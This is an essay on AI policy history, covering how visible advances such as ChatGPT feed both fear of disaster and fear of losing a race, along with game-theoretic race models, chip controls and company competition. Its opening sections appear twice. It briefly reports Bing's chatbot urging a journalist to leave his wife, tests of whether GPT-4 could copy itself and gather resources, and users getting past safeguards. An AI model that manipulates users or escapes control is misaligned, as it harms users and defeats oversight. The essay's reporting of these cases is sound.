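# How visible AI progress raises both fear of disaster and fear of falling behind

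## How one advance can raise two fears

In November 2022, the American company OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public, showing millions of people how capable artificial intelligence (AI) had become. Many of them were left worrying about what stronger systems might do and who would own the strongest ones. The same piece of news can therefore give a government or company both a reason to slow down, for fear of harm, and a reason to hurry, for fear of rivals.

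### Technical progress and noticed progress

ChatGPT was not much of a technical advance. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman of OpenAI said that its raw abilities on standard tests did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. His colleague Jan Leike added that outside developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. OpenAI had added some training on conversations and made the model easy to use. OpenAI executive Mira Murati told the venture capital firm a16z that the developers' version and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology", yet people reacted to them quite differently. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator, which introduced most people to the internet in 1994, although web browsers had existed since 1990.

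An advance can also go largely unnoticed by the public. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. On a test of how well AI systems repair real faults in public software, the best score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks, and some large papers were running headlines about AI slowing down. Lovely thinks this happened because hardly anyone does the graduate-level science or programming where the gains showed, while anybody could catch a chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

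A *visible advance* is a step in AI capability that people outside the field notice, whether it is technically large or small. ChatGPT was a visible advance, but o3 was not one for most of the public, though a government with its own testers might well have reacted to it. Public fear depends on what people see, so a political response can come long after the technical step that justified it, or can follow a step that was technically small.

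### From one demonstration to two fears

*Fear of disaster* is the worry that AI will cause large-scale harm, up to loss of human control or extinction. *Fear of falling behind* is the worry that a rival company or country will gain a lasting advantage in AI. This second worry is older than ChatGPT. In 2019, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* called the fear of being inferior an essential motive for AI research in China, the United States and Europe.

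Someone who thinks a chatbot is a toy has no reason to fear either disaster or falling behind. Both fears can arise when people see AI do something unexpected and revise their estimate of what it will be able to do in a few years. The current product may be harmless, but if its successors will be more powerful, a mistake or deliberate misuse can do more damage, and a rival who has them first gains more.

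Beyond that shared premise, the two fears depend on different beliefs about control. People who expect AI to be powerful and obedient have much to fear from a rival and less from the technology, while those who expect nobody to be able to control it should care little who wins the race, since the winner would suffer too. Most of the difficulty arises when AI might be controllable and might give the winner a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks of racing to build AI far cleverer than humans: a rival might get ahead, the race might start a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI.

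AI can easily create a *security dilemma* between states, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think it might feel compelled to if belief in a race takes hold.

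Whether any of this leads to a decision depends on how problems reach politicians. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in a 1984 book that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood come together, which opens a short "window". He used the term *focusing event* for a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he meant a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal possible harm, concern a definable area or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at practically the same time.

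ChatGPT meets only part of Birkland's definition. It arrived suddenly and everyone heard of it at the same time, but it didn't strike a particular town or group. It fits better with Kingdon's symbols, which he thinks catch on because they sum up something people already vaguely sense. An AI system that shut down a hospital's computers would meet Birkland's full definition. In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that even a disaster with a clear date and place soon becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits its aims. A striking AI demonstration has hardly any fixed meaning to begin with, so one camp can present it as proof that rules are overdue and another as proof that rules would hold the country back.

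### One head or two camps

One person can have both fears. When the American senator Chuck Schumer was preparing plans to regulate AI in 2023, he said both that he did not want China to get ahead and that "we've got to make sure there's safety and protection". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three companies building the most capable models, signed a statement that year calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Others mainly express one fear. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted to wait until something bad happened before regulating, because China was not stopping for regulation. These examples all come from prominent people, so we can't use them to judge how common each outlook is.

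A person can also hold both fears and use one to argue for the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race precisely because AI is dangerous. He reasoned that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety work, while a country level with its rival cannot. I think Rendall and colleagues would grant that this argument is coherent, but they answer that the plan depends on China not trying to keep up as the United States pulls ahead, and on Washington wanting to use its lead for safety when the time comes.

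## How one advance can raise two fears

ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, showed millions of people how capable artificial intelligence (AI) had become. It also raised worries about what such systems might do once they grew stronger and who would own the strongest ones. The same news can therefore push a government or a company both to slow down for fear of harm and to hurry for fear of rivals.

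### Technical progress and noticed progress

ChatGPT involved little technical progress. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman of OpenAI said that its raw abilities on standard tests did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. His colleague Jan Leike added that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. OpenAI had added some training on conversations and made the system easier to use. OpenAI executive Mira Murati told the venture capital firm a16z that the developers' version and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology", yet people reacted to them quite differently. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator, the 1994 program that introduced most people to the internet, although web browsers had existed since 1990.

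An advance can also go largely unnoticed. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) describes how little the public heard about o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024. On a test that asks AI systems to fix real bugs in public software, the best score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks, and some large newspapers were running headlines about AI slowing down. Lovely argues that most people don't do the specialised work where the gains showed, while anybody could catch a chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

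A *visible advance* is a step in AI capability, large or small, that people outside the field notice. ChatGPT was a visible advance. Most of the public didn't notice o3, though a government with its own testers might well have reacted to it. Public fear depends on what people notice, so a political response can come long after the technical step that justified it, or can follow a step that was technically small.

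### From one demonstration to two fears

*Fear of disaster* is the worry that AI will cause large-scale harm, up to loss of human control or extinction. *Fear of falling behind* is the worry that a rival company or country will gain a lasting advantage in AI. Worry about rivals is older than ChatGPT. In 2019, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* called the fear of being inferior an essential motive for AI research in China, the United States and Europe.

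When people see a machine do something they had not expected, they raise their estimate of what AI will be able to do in a few years. That higher estimate produces both fears, and someone who still thinks the chatbot is a toy has no reason to feel either. The current product may be harmless, but if its successors will be more powerful, an accident with one of them can do more damage, and a rival who has them first gains more.

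The two fears share that premise but differ on whether people can control AI. Someone who expects AI to be powerful and obedient has much to fear from a rival and less from the technology, while anyone who thinks it can't be controlled should care little who wins, because the winner would suffer the disaster too. The hard cases lie in between, where AI might be controllable and might give the winner a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people: a rival might overtake you, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI.

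Between states, AI can easily create a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. The researchers doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if the belief in a race takes hold.

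Whether any of this leads to a decision depends on how problems reach politicians. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in a 1984 book that policy can change when a problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood come together and open a short "window". He used the term *focusing event* for a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) write in *During Disaster* that he had in mind a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the idea to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal possible harm, concern a definable area or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

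ChatGPT meets only part of Birkland's definition. It arrived suddenly and publicly, but it struck no particular town or group. An AI system that shut down a hospital's computers would meet the full definition. ChatGPT fits better with Kingdon's symbols, which he thinks catch on because they sum up something people already vaguely sense. In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that even a disaster with a clear date and place becomes a symbol, and that each side gives it the meaning that suits its aims. A striking AI demonstration has hardly any fixed meaning to begin with, so one camp can present it as proof that rules are overdue, and another as proof that rules would make the country fall behind.

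### One head or two camps

One person can hold both fears. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 post from the newsletter *Navigating AI Risks*, quotes the American senator Chuck Schumer, who did not want to let China get ahead but added that "we've got to make sure there's safety and protection". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which all build advanced AI, signed a statement that year calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Other people mainly voice one fear. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted to wait until something bad happened before regulating, because China was not stopping for regulation. These few quotations don't show how common each outlook is.

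Some people treat the fear of disaster as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly because AI is dangerous, since a country with a healthy lead can use some of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan assumes America could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for that work. The second objection seems more damaging, because a lead would not make AI safer unless Washington used it that way.

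It matters for policy whether the same person holds both fears or separate camps hold them. An official who holds both weighs them against each other, and evidence can change the result, such as a worse accident than expected or a rival being further behind than expected. When separate camps hold them, an advance gives each camp new support for its case, and nobody has to change their mind. The outcome then depends more on who holds office and who organises better. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found something similar after natural disasters and industrial accidents, when interest groups often worked to expand an issue or contain it. A divided government may also act on both fears, with one department writing safety rules while another pays for faster development.

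*Regulate or Compete?* takes its title from the way Washington usually frames the choice, in which the United States either regulates AI or stays ahead of China. The post asks whether the risks are large enough to justify rules, whether those rules would slow innovation, and whether the American lead is big enough to absorb any slowdown. Its author concludes that the risks and the lead were both large enough to go ahead with rules, and that the dilemma may be false. Much of the reassurance comes from the state of the race in 2023, including the claim that American limits on chip sales all but guaranteed that China could not train the next generation of models. The argument weakens as the lead shrinks, although the author thought Washington would still have other tools, such as restrictions on investment.

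### An illustration with invented numbers

A hypothetical calculation shows how the two fears trade off, though no government calculates this way. Suppose that pressing on with AI adds a probability *d* of a disaster that causes a loss *D*, while slowing down adds a probability *b* of being overtaken, which causes a loss *L*. A government that minimises its expected loss slows down only if *d* × *D* is greater than *b* × *L*.

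| Situation | *d* × *D* (pressing on) | *b* × *L* (slowing) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% × 100 = 1 | 10% × 20 = 2 | Press on |
| An advance triples both losses | 1% × 300 = 3 | 10% × 60 = 6 | Press on |
| After the advance, a rival's breakthrough doubles *b* | 1% × 300 = 3 | 20% × 60 = 12 | Press on |
| After the advance, an accident raises *d* to 5% | 5% × 300 = 15 | 10% × 60 = 6 | Slow |

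The advance triples the loss on each side but doesn't change the government's choice. In every row, the loss from a disaster is five times the loss from being overtaken, so the government slows only when *d* is more than a fifth of *b*. Tripling both losses leaves that ratio the same. An advance that raised one loss more than the other could change the choice. If the same demonstration had multiplied *D* by seven and *L* by three, the comparison would be 7 against 6, and the government would slow even without an accident. That might happen if the demonstration newly convinced people that AI could escape control.

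This can be checked against history. If it is right, advances in general should raise both fears without settling which is stronger, while rivals' successes should push governments towards speed and accidents should make them more cautious. Evidence against it would include a serious accident after which governments sped up, or a rival's breakthrough that made them more careful.

The prediction covers only the direction of the pressure, not whether a law will result. DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters have little effect on the policy agenda and that a single event rarely creates an opening for policy change, because experience of a problem usually has to accumulate first. School shootings in the United States capture attention but seldom change policy, because the issue is so contested that each side floods the debate with its own account. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast,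 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

### What the sum leaves out

The invented government treats *b* as a fixed number, when in fact it depends on whether the rival slows too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which ruins both countries. A pausing state that wins has none, but is less likely to win. *C* is the cost of lost control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

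*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1

where *W* is the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and *P* is the chance that the other side wins when both make the same choice. For two evenly matched states, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold comes to about 1.6. If the rival races, the paper's matching formula puts it at about 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race whatever the other does. Above 8.9 both pause. In the wide band between, each does best to copy the other, and the result turns on trust.

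In the model, as in the simple sum, pausing can be in a country's own interest once losing control looks bad enough. The pull to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, which fits the prediction about rivals' successes. But the paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' own reading of expert surveys that vary widely. They also concede that they treat each country as a single rational actor, when a government facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the national interest.

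Racing can also raise *d*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways: less caution, less of the research needed to keep AI doing what people intend, and less chance of noticing signs of danger. Rendall and colleagues add secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Companies face the same pressure, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the result is that every firm spends less on safety than it would like while none improves its position. These claims are inferred from incentives, and the size of the effect is unknown. In the illustration, it needn't be large to change what the government should do. Suppose that after the advance the government's haste leads its rival to cut back on testing too, so that pressing on adds 2.5% to the chance of disaster instead of 1%. The comparison becomes 7.5 against 6, and the government should slow down. A government that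 counts only the risk from its own laboratories will press on.

Some measures lower both *d* and *b*, so they largely remove the choice between regulating and competing. Protecting models against theft is probably the clearest case. A country whose models are hard to steal can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Theft also puts powerful AI in more hands, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that each additional developer makes a coordinated pause harder. Rules that prevent accidents may work in a similar way. *Regulate or Compete?* cites the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, in which poorly enforced safety rules contributed to a disaster that devastated Japan's whole nuclear industry. An AI industry that suffered the same backlash would fall behind its rivals.

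## Before ChatGPT: Sputnik, AlphaGo and the first models of an AI race

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Radio amateurs in the United States could pick up its signal, and a rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Within a year the US government had founded NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for more teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. A "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's visible success that shocks a country into action. Commentators used the phrase for the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

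President Eisenhower's government had announced its own satellite programme in 1955, so Sputnik sped up work that Americans had already begun. Politicians also warned that the Soviet Union had opened a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. But by late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the United States was well ahead in missiles.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player who then topped the world rankings, three games to none. Two months later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

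In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business, popularised the idea that these matches were China's Sputnik moment. A foreign machine had beaten the best human players at a game that began in China more than two thousand years ago, and a large Chinese audience had watched Lee Sedol lose. The timing of the plan also seems to fit this idea.

But Chinese planners had started earlier. In July 2015, eight months before Lee Sedol's defeat, the State Council listed AI among eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" programme for bringing the internet into the rest of the economy. Government ministries followed with a three-year AI plan in May 2016, a year before Ke Jie lost. Officials are also unlikely to have drafted a national strategy covering research, industry, defence, education and law in the eight weeks after his defeat. AI was already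 a government priority before the match against Lee Sedol, though the match may well have made the strategy more ambitious or brought it forward, as Sputnik did for the American space programme.

The 2017 plan also called for the first AI laws and ethical rules by 2025, and for ways to assess and control the technology's risks, but foreign readers mostly noticed its goal for 2030. Defense One (2018) complained that China was pursuing plans to lead in AI while the United States had not yet put forward a strategy, though it also warned that automation could destabilise societies by disrupting employment. By April 2019 the White House had launched an American AI Initiative and the Pentagon had an AI strategy. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, counted more than a dozen governments with national AI initiatives.

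### A model of racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled how such a race could erode safety. They imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

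A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is large, a team usually can't close a gap in skill by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's.

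Take two teams with *e* at 1 and μ at 2, and suppose that chance gives one a capability of 1.2 and the other 1.0. The formulas in the paper lead to these results:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Winner's safety here | Risk of disaster here | Average risk over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (*e* × *n*) | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | *c* / (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) | 0.6 | 40% | 33% |
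| Everyone's | lead over second place / *e* | 0.2 | 80% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing have no reason to take risks in this case. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 10% risk of disaster, which cancels out the 5-point gain. So both teams stay at full safety.

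Teams that know everything are in a worse position. The weaker team can see that it is only 0.2 behind. If the stronger team took full precautions, the weaker one could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.8, and it would rather accept a slightly over 20% risk of disaster than lose for certain. The stronger team has to lower its safety in reply. They keep undercutting each other until the stronger team's safety is down to 0.2. At that point the weaker team would have to drop every precaution to catch up, which would make disaster certain, so it gives up.

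Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the average risks become 60%, 67% and 67%. Reducing enmity lowers the risk, and two teams with *e* at 0.5 face average risks of 0%, 19% and 23%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards methods where skipping precautions brings little advantage.

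### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Surprisingly, teams that know their own capability, or know everything, are always in more danger than teams that know nothing. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the average risk is 50% if the teams know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability and 67% if they know everything.

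Armstrong and colleagues thought the state of AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance. People knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. A visible advance reduces that ignorance by showing every competitor that a particular approach works and giving them some idea of who is ahead. In the model, this added knowledge is enough to make a race more dangerous.

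This result depends on the teams learning only about capability, because the model assumes they know from the start how safety affects the risk of disaster. A real demonstration can change beliefs about both capability and danger. If AlphaGo or ChatGPT had persuaded developers that precautions mattered more than they had thought, it could have made them more careful.

The teams in the model also can't make agreements, although knowing what a rival is doing could help each side check that the other is keeping its word. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust. In the model, safety precautions always slow a team down. A precaution that also made an AI more useful would weaken the pressure to skip it.

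*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes every team gets a payoff of 0 after a disaster, so a careful loser suffers as much as the reckless winner. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a different race, in which teams that ignore safety move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves. It also varies how many rounds of development the goal requires, since the temptation to ignore safety may depend on how close the goal is.

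Later papers differ on whether a large enough shared disaster would stop a race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues it would, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the catastrophe is. Sharing the loss can make it less of a deterrent, because a player who holds back may still suffer from a disaster that a rival causes. None of these models takes its values for enmity or skill from real laboratories, so they are more useful for showing which conditions matter than for estimating the risk.

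### The danger of calling it a race

Enmity is a fixed number in the 2013 model, but in real life people can raise it by talking about each other as enemies. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separate the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They worry that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They also look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together.

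The following year, CNAS's essay similarly argued that countries had more to fear from a rush to deploy unsafe AI systems than from falling behind. Russian president Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and the essay reported that this view had become common in capitals.

One objection is that avoiding the word "race" won't make a real competitor slow down. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the language partly described real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's stated ambitions. Their warning matters most when the belief in a race is wrong or exaggerated, as it was with the missile gap. It also matters if a government can start a race by preparing for one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build human-level AI is against a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents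 more likely to race too.

### What Americans thought in 2018

Surveys from this period show that both fears were already common, though neither was very strong. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 poll in which 2,000 American adults rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage various problems with AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. Preventing a US–China arms race scored 2.52. In a separate survey, 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences gave managing US–China competition only 1.77.

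That gap probably overstates the disagreement, and the people who ran the researchers' survey cautioned that the wording differed. The public had read a long description of two countries rushing to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, with possible accidents involving nuclear weapons. Anyone who gave that a high score may have been more afraid of a disaster than of China winning. The public also rated all thirteen problems as important, with scores between 2.47 and 2.62 in *Appendix C* from GovAI, the research centre where Zhang and Dafoe worked.

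Respondents gave the lowest score to accidents in critical AI systems, even though the question mentioned the death of a tenth of humanity or more. Zhang and Dafoe think people scored it low because it seemed unlikely. Respondents also put harm from AI near the bottom of a list of fifteen global risks for the next ten years. Yet when GovAI (2019) asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person, 12% expected it to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Many Americans seem to have thought advanced AI was close, while a smaller group feared its long-run effects.

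The Americans surveyed also weren't confident that their own country was ahead. Each person rated either American or Chinese AI research. Of those rating American research, 46% called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% of those rating Chinese research. GovAI contrasted this with a 2018 estimate that put China's AI capability at about half of America's. Eight years later, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was.

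The 2018 poll also included an experiment, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. One group read nothing more, while three others each read a short news article:

- The first said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior security official.
- The second warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
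- The third gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All four groups then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

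On average, people agreed weakly with both policies. Their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). That fits the idea that one person can hold both fears, though some respondents may not have noticed that the policies conflict.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, although GovAI doesn't explain what the percentage is measured against. People who read it were also somewhat more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The article about staying ahead of China changed little, perhaps because the introduction had already told everyone about an arms race. The Hawking article's lack of a clear effect is harder to explain, because it gave the same warning about war as the Musk article. The quotation or the speaker may account for the difference, so the result is weak evidence that warnings about disaster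 generally reduce support for racing.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced broad new *export controls*, or government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including many that foreign factories made with American technology. The rules also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without permission. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a large AI model, so the controls threatened to hold back China's AI companies as well as its armed forces.

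OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, almost eight weeks later, so it can't have been the cause. The idea of protecting a lead in chips was already circulating in Washington. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, had advised the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip-making. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

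The Commerce Department justified the controls more specifically, saying China could use the chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. American officials therefore feared both what a rival might do with AI and losing their own lead. No single AI demonstration prompted the controls. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. The restrictions also gave Beijing a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

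## ChatGPT and the contest between companies, 2022–2023

### An old model with a free chat window

OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a blog post and a single tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman, and worried that it would be a dud, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). On launch day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* described it as an early demo.

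ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that OpenAI had finished training in early 2022. Software developers could already pay to use such models, but ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser ask questions and follow-ups. OpenAI made this preview free because it wanted feedback (OpenAI, 2022). Altman later said that the company had kept urging customers to build something similar, and made its own only when nobody did. OpenAI's rules may be partly why nobody did, since they had long prohibited many kinds of chatbot.

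Thompson (2022) collected user figures in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. GPT-3, the 2020 model, gained a million users within two years. ChatGPT gained a million within five days and 100 million within two months, by the end of January 2023, and it received 1.6 billion visits in March. OpenAI reported ChatGPT's first million users, but the 100 million was an outside estimate, and one person can account for many visits. Even if the true number was half the estimate, ChatGPT reached fifty times as many people in two months as GPT-3 had in two years.

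### Google's "code red"

Three weeks after the launch, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared an emergency. Google earned most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and people who got direct answers from a chatbot might stop clicking on links. Chief executive Sundar Pichai overturned existing plans in order to speed up AI work, and he brought the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings (ETCentric, *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*). By January, Google hoped to launch more than 20 new products that year, as well as a version of its search engine with chatbot features (Ars Technica, *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight*).

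Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 and had let a limited number of people try from August 2022. Executives had held back a wider release partly because people relied on Google for facts, and wrong answers could damage its reputation. Millions of people used ChatGPT even though it also gave wrong answers. Google learned little about the technology from this, but it saw that delaying a release could do it more harm than it had thought.

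Microsoft, which had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, promised it billions of dollars more in January 2023. The launches then came quickly:

- On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA.
- On 7 February Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing, using a new OpenAI model.
- On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on it.
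- On 21 March Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain.

Both search companies had early problems with their chatbots. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors seem to have taken one wrong answer as a sign that Google was behind. In a long conversation with the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose, Bing's chatbot produced messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

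Google eventually caught up. In December 2025, Altman sounded the same alarm about Google's newer model (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google's managers couldn't have known in 2022 that they would catch up, and their effort after their own alarm may be why they did.

### How OpenAI tried to show caution

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* alongside the new model, describing the dangers that testers had looked for and what OpenAI had done about them. Outside experts had tried to get GPT-4 to help with weapons and hacking. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help. It found them ineffective at both, but didn't test the final version. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content.

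One section dealt with OpenAI's fear that racing between companies would lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It had also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of launching the model would affect the race. They expected that waiting another six months and publicising the launch less would slow the race. OpenAI added that keeping quiet has limited effect when a launch makes new abilities easy to access, which seems to be a lesson from ChatGPT.

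OpenAI spent about seven months preparing to launch GPT-4, starting in early August 2022. It didn't wait the extra six months considered in the forecasts, and it's unclear from the system card whether the forecasts delayed the launch at all. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety.

In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, used this episode as a case study in *Decoding Intentions*. The paper asks how governments and companies can get others to believe what they say about their intentions in AI. Its answer is *costly signals*, meaning statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it doesn't keep its word. There are four kinds:

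- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* come at the start, as when a government builds testing facilities.
- *Instalment costs* come later, as when a developer agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- *Reducible costs* come at the start but the sender can recover them over time, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

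CSET's researchers thought the system card had worked poorly as a signal. Specialists welcomed it, but ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and overshadowed it. OpenAI had presumably seen no need to test ChatGPT in as much detail, because customers were already using GPT-3.5. OpenAI's chief technology officer said in an interview in The Post-Journal (2023) that those customers had given the company high confidence about the model's limits, which supports that guess.

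That reasoning covered the model's possible effects on users, but not the possible effects of its popularity on competitors. CSET's researchers describe rivals trying to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews, with Google creating a "green lane" to approve products faster. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid this kind of race to the bottom. Complaints about copyright, working conditions and how easily users could get around its models' safeguards further muddled the company's message.

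### Anthropic's decision to wait

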